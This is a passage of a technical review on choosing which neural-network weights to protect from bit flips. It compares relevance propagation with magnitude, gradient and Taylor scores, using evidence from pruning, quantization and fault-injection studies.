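The most important missing comparison is with a gradient or Taylor score. LRP's scores are close to weight times gradient in the dense layers, so any advantage over magnitude may come just from using gradients. If so, an engineer could get the same benefit without LRP's rules.

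Magnitude can also be a weak baseline. When Yvinec and colleagues ranked the layers of plain networks with randomly deleted weights, weight times gradient, the gradient alone and GradCam++ (a more elaborate explanation method) all beat magnitude by the same wide margin. None of the ten scores they compared was best for every design and every kind of disturbance. They didn't rank single weights or test LRP, so their results don't apply directly to ranking weights with LRP.

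Soroush and colleagues don't say whether they computed relevance on images separate from the test images. If they used the same images for both, the LRP ranking used information about the test data that the magnitude ranking did not.

They also don't report error bars or how many times they repeated each experiment. Repetition matters because the result can depend on a few unlucky flips. Liu and Chen's language model collapsed in 26 of 500 runs. At that rate, there is a 59% chance that a study with ten runs would include no collapses.

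Both networks in the study are unquantized, with 32-bit weights. This limits the study's relevance to small devices, which usually store 8-bit weights. The researchers suggest testing other types of network and other bit flips.

Soroush and colleagues posted the paper on 4 July 2025. That appears to be the only version, and there seems to be no public code or independent replication. The code would probably resolve the main ambiguity by showing which weights the program corrupts and when it takes the vote.

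### LRP as a guide to critical neurons

Researchers have used LRP to choose neurons for protection since at least 2018. Ranking neurons doesn't require a score for each weight, and it produces a much shorter list. For example, AlexNet's first dense layer has 4,096 neurons, each with 9,216 incoming weights.

Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid presented one of the earliest such methods in *Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management*. They simulated hardware faults in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ILSVRC, the ImageNet competition's data, and protected neurons according to their predicted resilience. They report that their predictions were significantly more accurate than those of existing methods. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe-NEureka* that the method assigns critical neurons to protected processing units on a chip and the others to less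 reliable hardware.

Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, say that LRP outperformed an existing method, gradient-based prediction. They explain that a gradient measures the output's sensitivity to small changes in a neuron, while relevance measures the neuron's whole contribution to the output. They average each neuron's relevance over a set of training samples.

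This explanation works well for faults that switch a neuron off, because relevance under the basic rule estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. But Schorn and colleagues note that the critical errors are mostly changes from a low activation to a high one. If a neuron's activation is zero on an image, its relevance under the basic rule is also zero, even though a flip could make the activation very large. Averaging over many images reduces this problem, because a neuron that is inactive on one image is often active on others. The advantage over gradients is therefore an experimental result and could differ for other faults.

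#### Predicting sensitivity from layer size

Schorn and colleagues went on to predict the sensitivity of whole network designs from the conservation of relevance. They start each sample with a relevance of 1 at the correct class, so the neurons in every layer share a total of 1. In a layer with $n$ neurons, the average relevance is therefore

$$E[r] = \frac{1}{n}$$

The average neuron in a layer of 100 has a relevance of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 in a layer of 10,000. In earlier tests, higher relevance was associated with a greater chance of a wrong classification, so small layers were expected to be more sensitive to bit flips.

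The index sums these averages over all layers, with two adjustments. It multiplies a layer's value by four if the next layer uses max-pooling over patches of four, because pooling discards information but tends to let large errors through. It also raises the value for layers whose outputs are added together, since the sum contains errors from both.

Computing the index requires no images or trained weights. The researchers nevertheless found that its predictions correlated strongly with measured sensitivity in networks for CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. They measured sensitivity as the probability that bit flips in the activations would change the predicted class.

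This supports using relevance to compare layers, but it also means that the number of neurons in a layer can predict much of its sensitivity without any LRP calculation. Part of LRP's success in ranking the whole network could therefore come from layer size, which is another reason to ask which layers the weights in the Shiraz study came from.

Schorn and colleagues also used their resilience estimates to modify trained networks, aiming to make them more tolerant of bit flips so that the hardware needs less error correction. *An Efficient Bit-Flip Resilience Optimization Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly lower worst-case failure rates after a bit flip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ILSVRC.

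#### Hardening neurons and protecting weight bits

In *GLRP*, Bahnsen, Berger and Fey (2023) used LRP to find crucial neurons in trained networks, which can then be hardened against hardware faults or attacks with any suitable technique. They report, from a mathematical argument and experiments, that hardening these neurons reduces or even eliminates wrong predictions. The method is only useful if hardening a small share of neurons is enough, because protecting every neuron would also prevent all errors caused by faults in neurons.

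Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Low-Precision DNNs using Explainable AI*, come closer to the problem of stored weights. They built an open-source tool that simulates lasting memory errors, which corrupt weights, and brief computation errors, which corrupt activations. They then used explanation methods to find the important bits in the weights, which they protected with error-correcting codes, and the important activations, which they triplicated. Their work targets networks quantized to 8 bits or fewer, a format the Shiraz study did not cover.

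According to Soroush and colleagues, the explanation method was DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for an image with its output for a reference input, such as a blank image, and divides the difference among the neurons. It is closely related to LRP. In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT's usual rule gives the same scores as LRP's basic rule if the reference input is all zeros.

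Sabih and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier work on protecting selected bits. It is probably the closest predecessor of the Shiraz study, since both use an explanation method to decide which parts of the stored weights to protect. Soroush and colleagues discuss it in their introduction but don't include it in their experiments.

The abstracts of these neuron and bit studies contain no accuracy figures and no comparison with weight magnitude. In later work, Schorn and colleagues name only one competing method, gradient-based prediction. These studies therefore make it more plausible that relevance can identify critical parts of a network, but they don't show that it does so better than magnitude. A good ranking of neurons also doesn't imply a good ranking of the thousands of weights that feed each one.

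#### Whether one score per neuron is enough

*DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) criticizes four earlier papers that use LRP to find critical neurons. It argues that these methods don't measure reliability and lose information by combining a neuron's scores for different output classes. A combined score doesn't show when a neuron is critical for one class but unimportant for the rest.

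Their own method looks for the size of error that would change the network's decision. In their small example, the prediction changes if a fault lowers a neuron's value by more than 5.39, while smaller decreases and any increase leave the prediction unchanged. A relevance score gives no such threshold, so it can't show whether a particular flip is harmful.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues injected single-bit faults into the neurons of six networks. They used the predicted thresholds to classify each fault as critical or non-critical, then compared each prediction with the network's actual behavior. On images they hadn't used to find the thresholds, more than 99.9% of the predictions in each category were correct. The test covers only one fault at a time in a neuron's output, but the faults were placed at random, so the choice of locations didn't favor the method.

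## Evidence from pruning and quantization

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing some of its weights, neurons or filters. A program ranks them, deletes the lowest-ranked ones and checks how much accuracy remains. Several groups have used pruning to compare LRP rankings with magnitude rankings. Their results are relevant to protecting weights from bit flips because flipping bit 29 also effectively deletes a weight.

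However, pruning tests whether a ranking puts the right filters at the bottom, and choosing what to protect depends on the top. If a network stays accurate after losing its lowest-ranked 55% of filters, the filters it can't do without are probably in the top 45%. That doesn't show which weights belong in the top 1%, which is what an engineer who can protect only 1% of them needs to know. Results at high pruning rates are therefore more informative about protection, because few filters are left.

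Many pruning experiments also retrain the network after each deletion, which lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones. A device in use can't retrain its network after a bit flip, so experiments without retraining are closer to this situation.

### LRP against magnitude for whole filters

In a 2019 preprint, Yeom and colleagues compared ranking by LRP with ranking by magnitude, gradient and a Taylor score based on the loss. They ranked whole filters and neurons rather than single weights, and used the LRP rule with $\beta = 0$.

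#### Small networks

The next table gives percentage accuracies on the training data from the small-network experiment described earlier, in which the researchers removed 1,000 of the 3,000 hidden neurons without retraining. The data-dependent scores used five samples per class.

| Dataset | Unpruned | Magnitude | Taylor | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 99.9 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 99.9 |
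| Circle | 100.0 | 97.1 | 87.2 | 82.2 | 99.9 |
| Multi | 95.0 | 91.0 | 77.3 | 68.0 | 91.9 |

LRP beat magnitude by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points, while the Taylor and gradient scores did far worse than either. The researchers then tested the pruned networks on new samples with a lot of added noise. LRP did best on two of the three datasets, and magnitude did best on "moon", where the two classes form interlocking crescents. On all three, the networks pruned with LRP behaved most like the unpruned ones.

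LRP and magnitude kept very different neurons. The 250 neurons ranked highest by each method overlapped by 8.3% on "moon", 8.6% on "circle" and 23.2% on "multi". Two random selections of 250 from 3,000 would share 8.3% on average, so the overlap on the first two datasets was about what chance would produce. Yeom and colleagues conclude that both methods found valid but completely different ways to prune the network.

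These networks evidently had so many spare neurons that very different subsets could perform the same task. High accuracy after pruning shows that the remaining neurons are sufficient, but not that corrupting them would do the most harm.

#### Image networks with retraining

The researchers next adapted four image networks trained on ImageNet to other datasets. They removed 5% of the filters at a time and retrained after each step. The table shows some of the resulting test accuracies, in percent. Scene 15 contains 15 kinds of natural scene, Event 8 contains eight kinds of sports event, and Flower 102 contains 102 species of flower.

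| Network | Dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Magnitude | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16 | Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| AlexNet | Cats and dogs | 60% | 96.8 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
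| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 87.8 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

LRP outperformed magnitude in most cases, by five to six points on ResNet-50 but by only two or three on the harder VGG-16 tasks. Magnitude did very slightly better in the two AlexNet cases shown. On CIFAR-10, pruning raised accuracy whichever score was used, possibly because it removed filters for ImageNet classes that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain.

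Removing the same share of filters doesn't remove the same number of weights, because filters differ in size. On Scene 15, pruning by LRP left VGG-16 with 49.7 million weights, compared with 56.2 million for pruning by magnitude. But on Event 8, LRP left ResNet-50 with slightly more weights, 14.1 million compared with 13.5 million. LRP's higher accuracy therefore doesn't come simply from keeping more weights.

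#### Image networks without retraining

LRP's advantage was much larger without retraining. In one experiment, the researchers reduced ImageNet networks to three random classes and averaged the results over 20 such choices. The largest gap between LRP and magnitude at any pruning rate was 27.1 points on VGG-16, 48.3 on ResNet-18 and 30.2 on ResNet-50. The largest gaps between LRP and the Taylor score were 9.6, 61.8 and 51.8 points.

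In another experiment, the researchers pruned the networks for the narrower task of telling cats from dogs. When they used LRP to choose which filters to remove, accuracy stayed close to 100% as pruning continued, except in VGG-16. In two of its 20 runs, accuracy dropped suddenly after about half the filters were gone, then recovered with further pruning. They investigated the drop but could not explain it.

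Part of this advantage comes from the task. A network trained on 1,000 classes has many filters that are useless for telling three of them apart. LRP uses images of the three classes and can rank those filters low, but magnitude gives no information about which classes remain. LRP would not have this advantage on a device that uses all its classes. The Taylor and gradient scores used the same images and still did worse than LRP, so task information can't explain LRP's whole advantage.

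These results also don't apply to ranking individual weights, because the rule with $\beta = 0$ gives most negative weights the same score. The basic rule does distinguish between them, but the closely related loss-based Taylor score performed worse than magnitude in the small networks.

### Cascading loss of accuracy

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Pruning by explaining revisited*, optimizing attribution methods for pruning and extending the approach to transformers. They compute relevance once and remove filters in the resulting order, whereas Yeom and colleagues recompute it after every pruning step.

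Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, compared the two methods with magnitude on four ImageNet networks. They used two randomly chosen classes with 30 images each, did not retrain the networks, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The next table shows the average accuracy over all pruning rates up to 95%, where 1 would mean no mistakes. The last column is their own method.

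| Network | Magnitude | Relevance computed once | Relevance recomputed | Relevance with accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.429 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 0.394 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.839 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.439 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.362 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 |

An engineer protecting a network has to rank its weights before any fault occurs, so the second and third columns are encouraging. Relevance computed once on the intact network did nearly as well as relevance recomputed during pruning, and slightly better on the two ResNets. Yasui and colleagues, citing Hatefi and colleagues, describe the epsilon rule as effective for pruning, so LRP's success with filters is probably not limited to the rule with $\beta = 0$.

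#### How the loss spreads

Both earlier methods could suddenly lose one class altogether. Yasui and colleagues explain this as a chain reaction:

1. Pruning happens to damage one class more than the others.
2. Less signal reaches that class's output.
3. LRP therefore has less relevance to pass back from that output.
4. The filters that serve the class fall in the ranking.
5. The next round of pruning removes some of them, and the class gets worse still.

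This explanation assumes that LRP starts from the class score. Yeom and colleagues' original method instead starts with a relevance of 1 for every sample, which should prevent the third step. A damaged network can still distribute that relevance badly, though.

Ranking the weights only once, while the network is intact, prevents the chain reaction. However, weights that matter for a class may still be ranked too low if the network was less confident about that class from the start.

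#### Checking accuracy during pruning

As a remedy, Yasui and colleagues check the accuracy of every class after each step and combine these accuracies with the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one class has low accuracy. Two classes at 90% have a harmonic mean of 90%, but the mean is 89% for classes at 100% and 80%, and zero for classes at 100% and 0%.

If the mean falls, the program undoes the step and removes half as many filters. If removing just one filter lowers the mean, the program tries up to ten low-ranked filters and removes the one that does the least damage. On VGG-16, recomputing relevance alone gave an average worst-class accuracy of 0.493 with one random seed and 0.395 with another. Adding this procedure raised those figures to 0.792 and 0.826.

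Applying the same checks to pruning by magnitude raised its average accuracy on VGG-16 from 0.429 to 0.812. Recomputed relevance beat magnitude by 0.320 without the checks, but by only 0.052 with them.

Most of the disadvantage of ranking by magnitude disappeared once the program tested its choices on images from the task. These tests prevent sudden collapses, but they also add information about the task that the magnitudes don't contain. An engineer choosing weights to protect could similarly rank them with a simple score, then directly test those near the cut-off.

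### Scores for pruning language models

In 2025 Hatefi and colleagues applied attribution-guided pruning to large language models. A natural alternative for these models is a score that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of its input activation. Computing this score requires a forward pass but no backward pass.

This score is closely related to relevance. Under LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network, a weight's relevance is $a_i w_{ij}$ times the gradient $\partial f/\partial z_j$, which is the same for every weight that feeds neuron $j$. On a single sample, ranking those weights by absolute relevance gives the same order as ranking them by $|a_i w_{ij}|$, unless the gradient is zero. The backward pass can change the order only when weights that feed different neurons are ranked together, or when relevance is combined across samples and the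 gradient gives some samples more influence than others.

Sun and colleagues' method ranks the weights separately for each output neuron, where its scores differ least from LRP's. If LRP beats magnitude in an experiment that leaves out this method, the result doesn't show whether the backward pass helped or whether including the activations was enough.

Applying attribution to language models also requires choosing where the attribution should start. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It found that the natural starting point, the model's score for the answer, saturates in every such model tested. This is probably because the answer is almost certain once the reasoning has been written, which leaves little for the importance scores to measure.

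Pruning with these scores destroyed the models' ability to reason but hardly changed their perplexity. The choice of metric therefore matters as much as the starting point, because someone who checked only perplexity would have concluded that the pruning had worked.

The study also couldn't locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. If the same is true of weights, a list of individually critical weights may be unreliable in large language models, even if the score correctly identifies larger critical regions.

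### Relevance for single weights in low-bit networks

ECQx, a quantization method by Becking and colleagues, is closer to the problem of protecting weights because it scores individual weights rather than filters. Ordinary quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. ECQx also bases this choice on the weight's relevance and how much information each permitted value carries.

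Quantization that rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value sets the smallest weights to zero, as pruning by magnitude does, because zero is one of the permitted values. Taking relevance into account as well can keep a small weight from becoming zero if the network depends on it, and can set a larger but irrelevant weight to zero.

Becking and colleagues report that quantization guided by relevance produces networks with only 2 to 5 bits per weight and many weights set to zero, while maintaining or improving accuracy. Their results suggest that relevance provides information about individual weights that magnitude doesn't. The results don't show how much damage a bit flip would do, because training continues during quantization and the other weights can adjust to each change.

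Agreement between two scores doesn't show that either is accurate. *Looking for feedback*, a Hugging Face forum post that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a test of four scores used for quantizing language models. The writer knocked out one channel of weights at a time in three small models and measured how much the output changed. The four scores agreed with each other far more than chance would predict, but mostly because they all used the same statistic about the inputs. After the writer removed that statistic's influence, three of the scores barely tracked the measured changes in output, while the fourth, which was based on gradients, still tracked them.

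### Large weights and important weights

The studies so far compare magnitude with other scores, but Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared it with measured damage in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They ranked single weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", and did not test LRP.

The experiments used LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 images in 100 classes. Each network's weights, excluding biases, were sorted by magnitude and divided into tenths.

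#### How far the two rankings overlap

The first experiment ranked weights by how much accuracy fell when each one alone was set to zero. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth of this ranking were also in the top tenth by magnitude, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Magnitude is therefore better than chance at finding the weights whose deletion lowers accuracy most, but it misses about three quarters of them.

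The largest 1% to 2% of weights matched the important weights better than the rest of the largest 10% did on Mini-ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues summarize the overlap as about 25% at most, but in their appendix they report 42% for a small LeNet trained on charts of futures prices. They also acknowledge that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. They tested on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of 1/6,000, and many weights must tie. Noise and ties push the measured overlap towards 10%. The true overlap in the ResNets may therefore be higher than 25%, and the LeNet result is more reliable.

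The lower tenths are harder to interpret because the formula in the paper doesn't match the reported figures. The formula counts overlaps between growing sets, so its ten values would have to add up to 1,000%, but the ten values in the appendix add up to 129%. The reported values make sense if each tenth by magnitude was compared with the same tenth by damage, in which case the overlap expected by chance would be 10% for each tenth. Both methods of counting give the same value for the top tenth, so the mismatch doesn't affect the main result.

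#### Changing the weights without deleting them

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed all the weights in one tenth of the list at once, either by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. They report that some of these changes lowered accuracy by 45% to 80% when applied to the largest tenth, compared with 3% to 7% for a random tenth. The full results for the two ResNets range more widely, from 15.7% to 79.3% for the largest tenth and from 2.4% to 10.7% for a random tenth.

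These percentages are probably shares of the total damage in each row, although the paper describes them as percentage points of accuracy lost. In 15 of the 16 rows, the figures for the ten tenths and the random selection add up to 100, to within 0.02, and losses of accuracy would have no reason to do so. This would also explain the figure of 72 for ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, where the scale of the accuracy chart stops at about 40%.

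Shares can still show which weights are more sensitive. If they are proportional to the accuracy lost, multiplying or dividing the largest tenth of the weights reduced accuracy by 12 to 29 times as much as doing the same to a random tenth. But as Chen and colleagues point out, multiplying or dividing changes large weights by larger amounts, so much of this difference comes from the design of the test.

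Adding or subtracting a fixed amount is a fairer test, and it resembles a bit flip in an 8-bit integer, which shifts large and small weights by the same amount. The next table gives the figures for addition, in percent.

| Network and dataset | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 32.9 | 17.6 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
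| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 36.2 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

For addition and subtraction together, changing the largest tenth of the weights did three to nine times as much damage as changing a random tenth. This is a surprisingly good result for ranking by magnitude, because the size of the change doesn't depend on the weight. It suggests that large weights tend to be where the network is more sensitive.

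The distribution of large weights across layers may be part of the reason. If the largest weights are concentrated in a few small layers, changing the top tenth of the magnitude ranking can shift most of the weights in those layers in the same direction. A random tenth would be spread much more thinly across the layers. Scattered bit flips would be too, so the advantage of ranking by magnitude could be smaller for real faults.

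Among the smaller weights, the damage follows no clear pattern. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from weights in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, changing any one of three lower tenths did more damage than changing the largest tenth. This happened only with particular datasets and operations, and they give no estimates of random variation, so they treat the result as an observation rather than an established effect.

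#### Damage that retraining cannot repair

In the third experiment, they held one tenth of the weights at zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. The networks recovered unless the missing tenth contained the largest weights. Without those weights, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is what guessing would achieve. The paper's abstract gives a much smaller loss, 10% to 20% below the original accuracy. LeNet also lost accuracy but remained better than guessing.

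Chen and colleagues then divided the largest tenth of the weights into narrower bands. In the ResNets, the permanent damage came from removing a band around the largest 0.1% of the weights. Retraining almost fully repaired the damage from removing the other bands.

One possible explanation is that this band contains the scaling factors from batch normalization, each of which multiplies a whole channel. These factors start training at 1, much larger than most convolution weights, and the PyTorch library stores them under the name "weight". Yeom and colleagues count 4,800 filters and 11.2 million parameters in ResNet-18, so one factor per filter makes up 0.04% of the network. The share is 0.11% for ResNet-50. Permanently setting these factors to zero would disable whole channels. The standard LeNet-5 has no batch normalization, and its accuracy stayed above chance.

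This explanation may be wrong, because Chen and colleagues define their weights as those of the filters, which would exclude the scaling factors. It is still worth checking, because many devices merge the factors into the convolution weights before use, and the vital band might then disappear.

#### How a poor ranking can find the vital weights

The two rankings can overlap little even when a small group of large weights is vital, because overlap counts every weight equally, however much damage removing it causes. Suppose 1,000 of a network's million weights account for nearly all the possible damage. If those 1,000 are also the largest, protecting the top 0.1% by magnitude prevents nearly all of that damage. But if the two rankings order the other 999,000 weights almost independently, their top tenths will overlap by little more than 10%.

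Magnitude could therefore work well for a very small budget but poorly for a larger one. LRP may find many of the same vital weights, but it would rank a large weight lower if its gradient is close to zero on the calibration set. To protect a network better than magnitude does, LRP has to keep the vital weights near the top and also find small weights that do damage when changed. The 25% overlap reported by Chen and colleagues leaves plenty of small weights for LRP to find, though changing many of them may do very little damage.

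## Other ways to choose what to protect

LRP should be compared with other methods besides plain magnitude, which is the simplest alternative. An engineer could also rank weights by a Taylor score, combine magnitude with rules about layers, or rank layers or single bits instead of weights. Another option is to protect the same bit in every weight, which requires no ranking.

### Ranking weights by a Taylor score

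Aspis, the protection library that Schmedding and colleagues built for PyTorch, scores each weight by

$$I(w) = \left(w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

Aspis multiplies each weight by its gradient and squares the result, a Taylor score adapted from a method for pruning filters. Squaring removes the sign but ranks the weights in the same order as the absolute value would. LRP's basic rule also amounts to weight times gradient, so Aspis is the closest alternative to LRP.

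The researchers tested whether high-scoring weights are critical by injecting faults into the convolution layers of three networks trained on ImageNet. They assumed that the memory already corrects single-bit errors, so each fault flipped two random bits of one 32-bit weight. They tested 1,000 random weights, the 100 largest weights and the 500 weights with the highest Taylor scores, one at a time. The table shows what percentage of each group was critical, meaning that the fault made the network misclassify nearly every image it had classified correctly.

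| Network | Random weights | Largest weights | Highest Taylor scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 5.3 | 1 | 98 |
| Inception v3 | 2.7 | 12 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 4 | 71.4 |

At face value, the Taylor score is far better than magnitude at finding critical weights. On Inception v3, 23% of the high-scoring weights did moderate damage, causing the network to misclassify 5% to 28% of images.

However, the percentages in the last column are too high for randomly chosen bits. A 32-bit weight has 23 fraction bits, so both bits fall in the fraction in 51% of random pairs, and the weight then changes by less than a factor of two. If those small changes were harmless, at most about 49% of the weights would count as critical. The reported 65% to 98% would mean that a small change to a single weight often makes a network misclassify almost everything, which is hard to believe. The program may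 not have chosen the bits at random in this part of the test.

The results for magnitude are within the possible range, since a random pair of bits includes the sign bit or bit 30 in 12% of cases. The comparison is fair only if the program chose bits the same way for all three groups. The Taylor score may still be better than magnitude, but these figures don't reliably measure how much better.

The choice of layer may also explain part of the difference. Aspis ranks the weights of all the convolution layers in one list, and its top 1% includes 95.8% of the weights in VGG-19's first layer. Most of the critical weights it found in VGG-19 were in early layers.

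### What Aspis saved under random faults

When the researchers protected the top 1% of weights and injected faults into the most important ones, no fault caused a misclassification. That result was certain in advance, because Aspis had copies of the weights that the faults struck. The Shiraz experiment may have the same flaw, depending on how its description is read.

Faults in randomly chosen weights are a better test. The next table gives the percentage of two-bit faults that caused misclassifications on ImageNet. The last column shows the results for Ranger, which limits activations to the range they had on sample data, so a corrupted weight can't pass on a huge value. Ranger doesn't require the engineer to rank any weights.

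| Network | No protection | Top 1% protected | Top 10% protected | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Inception v3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Protecting the top 1% of weights prevented between 8% and 41% of the harmful faults, whereas protecting a random 1% would prevent about 1% if faults are spread evenly. Protecting the next 9% lowered the rates by at most another 0.3 percentage points, about as much as protecting a random 9% would. The score seems useful for finding harmful weights at the very top of the ranking but of little use further down. These differences are uncertain because they come from small numbers of harmful faults.

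Two details of the data need checking. The unprotected rate for VGG-19 is 2.0% in this test but 5.3% in the earlier one. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 also have identical two-bit results without protection in this test, for both random and important weights, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

The reductions on CIFAR-10 are also larger than they could be if faults were spread evenly across the weights. With three flipped bits per fault, protecting 1% of VGG-19's weights lowered the rate from 6.2% to 2.8%, although only about 1% of evenly spread faults would hit protected weights. The program may have chosen a layer first and then a weight within it, which would hit the small early layers much more often than real radiation would.

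Schmedding and colleagues also tested a driving network in a simulator, on a straight road. The car crashed in 5.8% of runs with random faults and in 12% of runs with faults in high-scoring weights. The second rate is about twice the first, a much smaller difference than in the image tests. Ranger reduced the 12% to 0.4%, and Aspis reduced it to zero, again by protecting the weights that had the faults.

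Aspis adds little running time. Protecting 1% of the convolution weights made the ImageNet tests 0.8% to 1.5% slower, while ordinary triplication of all of them added 125% to 299%. Structural Coding, a method that uses checksums to protect nearly all the weights, adds 3.5% to the running time of ResNet-50 and 14.1% to its memory use, compared with 1.4% and 0.15% for Aspis at 1%. (The memory figures are again shares of all the memory in use.)

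### Large weights in early layers

The strongest evidence for ranking by magnitude comes from sign flips. Galil and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) ranked weights by magnitude and added rules about the weights' location in the network. Their method needs no data or forward pass.

They explain why magnitude should work by using the curvature term, which dominates once training has brought the average gradient close to zero. For a sign flip, it gives

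$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ww}(-2w)^2 = 2H_{ww}w^2$$

Here $H_{ww}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. If the curvature is about the same for every weight in a layer, ranking them by magnitude gives the right order. The same argument applies to deletion, where the estimate is a quarter as large. It doesn't justify comparing magnitudes between layers, because the curvature can differ widely between them, and it doesn't apply to flips in 8-bit integers.

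Experiments by Galil and colleagues on 48 ImageNet networks fit this explanation. In many of the networks, even 100,000 random sign-bit flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. Flipping the signs of the largest weights did serious damage in most networks, and the damage increased when the researchers flipped only weights in early layers and at most one per convolution kernel. With these restrictions, ten flips removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 43 of the 48 networks.

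Restricting the choice to early layers made a large difference in ShuffleNetV2, whose largest weights are in its later layers. Galil and colleagues found that flipping the signs of its five largest weights removed only 0.39% of its accuracy, while flipping the signs of five large weights from the first ten layers removed 99.8%. Ranking all of this network's weights by magnitude would therefore put the wrong ones first, but ranking only those in early layers by magnitude finds some that are vital.

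These results provide a stronger baseline for LRP than the single magnitude list in the Shiraz study. If LRP outperforms that list but not a magnitude ranking restricted to early layers, an engineer can use the restricted ranking to get the same advantage without data.

#### What a gradient added

Galil and colleagues also tried a score that adds a Taylor term and a rough estimate of curvature to the magnitude. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass on a random input, so it still needs no real data. In the image networks, choosing weights by this score did more damage than choosing them by magnitude alone.

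The researchers tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems, with mixed results. In the first five blocks of Qwen3-4B, about 30 sign flips chosen by magnitude removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 28 chosen with the gradient removed 95.3%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron Nano 8B, where the flips could come from any layer, choosing by magnitude produced sets of fewer than 100 flips that removed more than 90% of the accuracy, and choosing with the gradient did not. Adding a gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking. But this gradient came from one random input, which makes it a poor substitute for LRP or Taylor scores averaged over real samples, so those scores may not fail in the same way.

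#### Protection against chosen and random flips

Galil and colleagues report that protecting a small fraction of the vulnerable sign bits is a practical defence against such attacks. This is plausible, because so few weights account for the damage. But protecting the top weights in one ranking works best against an attacker who uses the same ranking. An attacker who ranks weights differently might find critical ones that the defender left unprotected.

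Protecting sign bits would help much less against errors caused by radiation or low voltage than against an attacker. If 100,000 random sign flips often leave accuracy unchanged, there is little damage to prevent. The usefulness of a ranking therefore depends on whether an attacker chooses which bits flip or they flip at random.

### Ranking layers

An engineer who uses magnitude to choose weights only from early layers assumes that those layers are the sensitive ones. Yvinec and colleagues tested whether scores can identify the sensitive layers. The next table extends their results, described earlier, to other network designs and to a second disturbance, which makes large changes to some weights, much as bit flips do. It shows the percentage of networks in which each score ranked all the layers correctly by sensitivity.

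| Design | Disturbance | Magnitude | Gradient | Weight times gradient | Best of ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Weights set to zero | 25 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Plain | Large changes | 32 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Skip connections | Weights set to zero | 46 | 47 | 43 | 77 |
| Skip connections | Large changes | 30 | 30 | 32 | 72 |
| Transformer | Weights set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Transformer | Large changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

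The test is strict, because one misplaced layer counts as a failure. Across networks with two to six layers, guessing would give the right order about 14% of the time on average, so magnitude's 25% is weak. In plain networks, the gradient alone did as well as weight times gradient, so including the weight's size added nothing.

Gradients lost their advantage in networks with skip connections. The best scores were GradCam++ and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under small random changes to the weights. No score did well for transformers, and the three simplest almost never found the right order.

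The test did not include LRP among its ten scores, but the results provide some indirect evidence about it. The weight-times-gradient score uses the gradient of the network's output rather than the loss, so in a plain ReLU network it matches LRP's basic rule if that output is the class score. LRP would then also reach 76%, but weight times gradient would give the same result without LRP. The test provides no direct evidence about the other LRP rules or about networks with skip connections or attention.

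#### Using the layer scores

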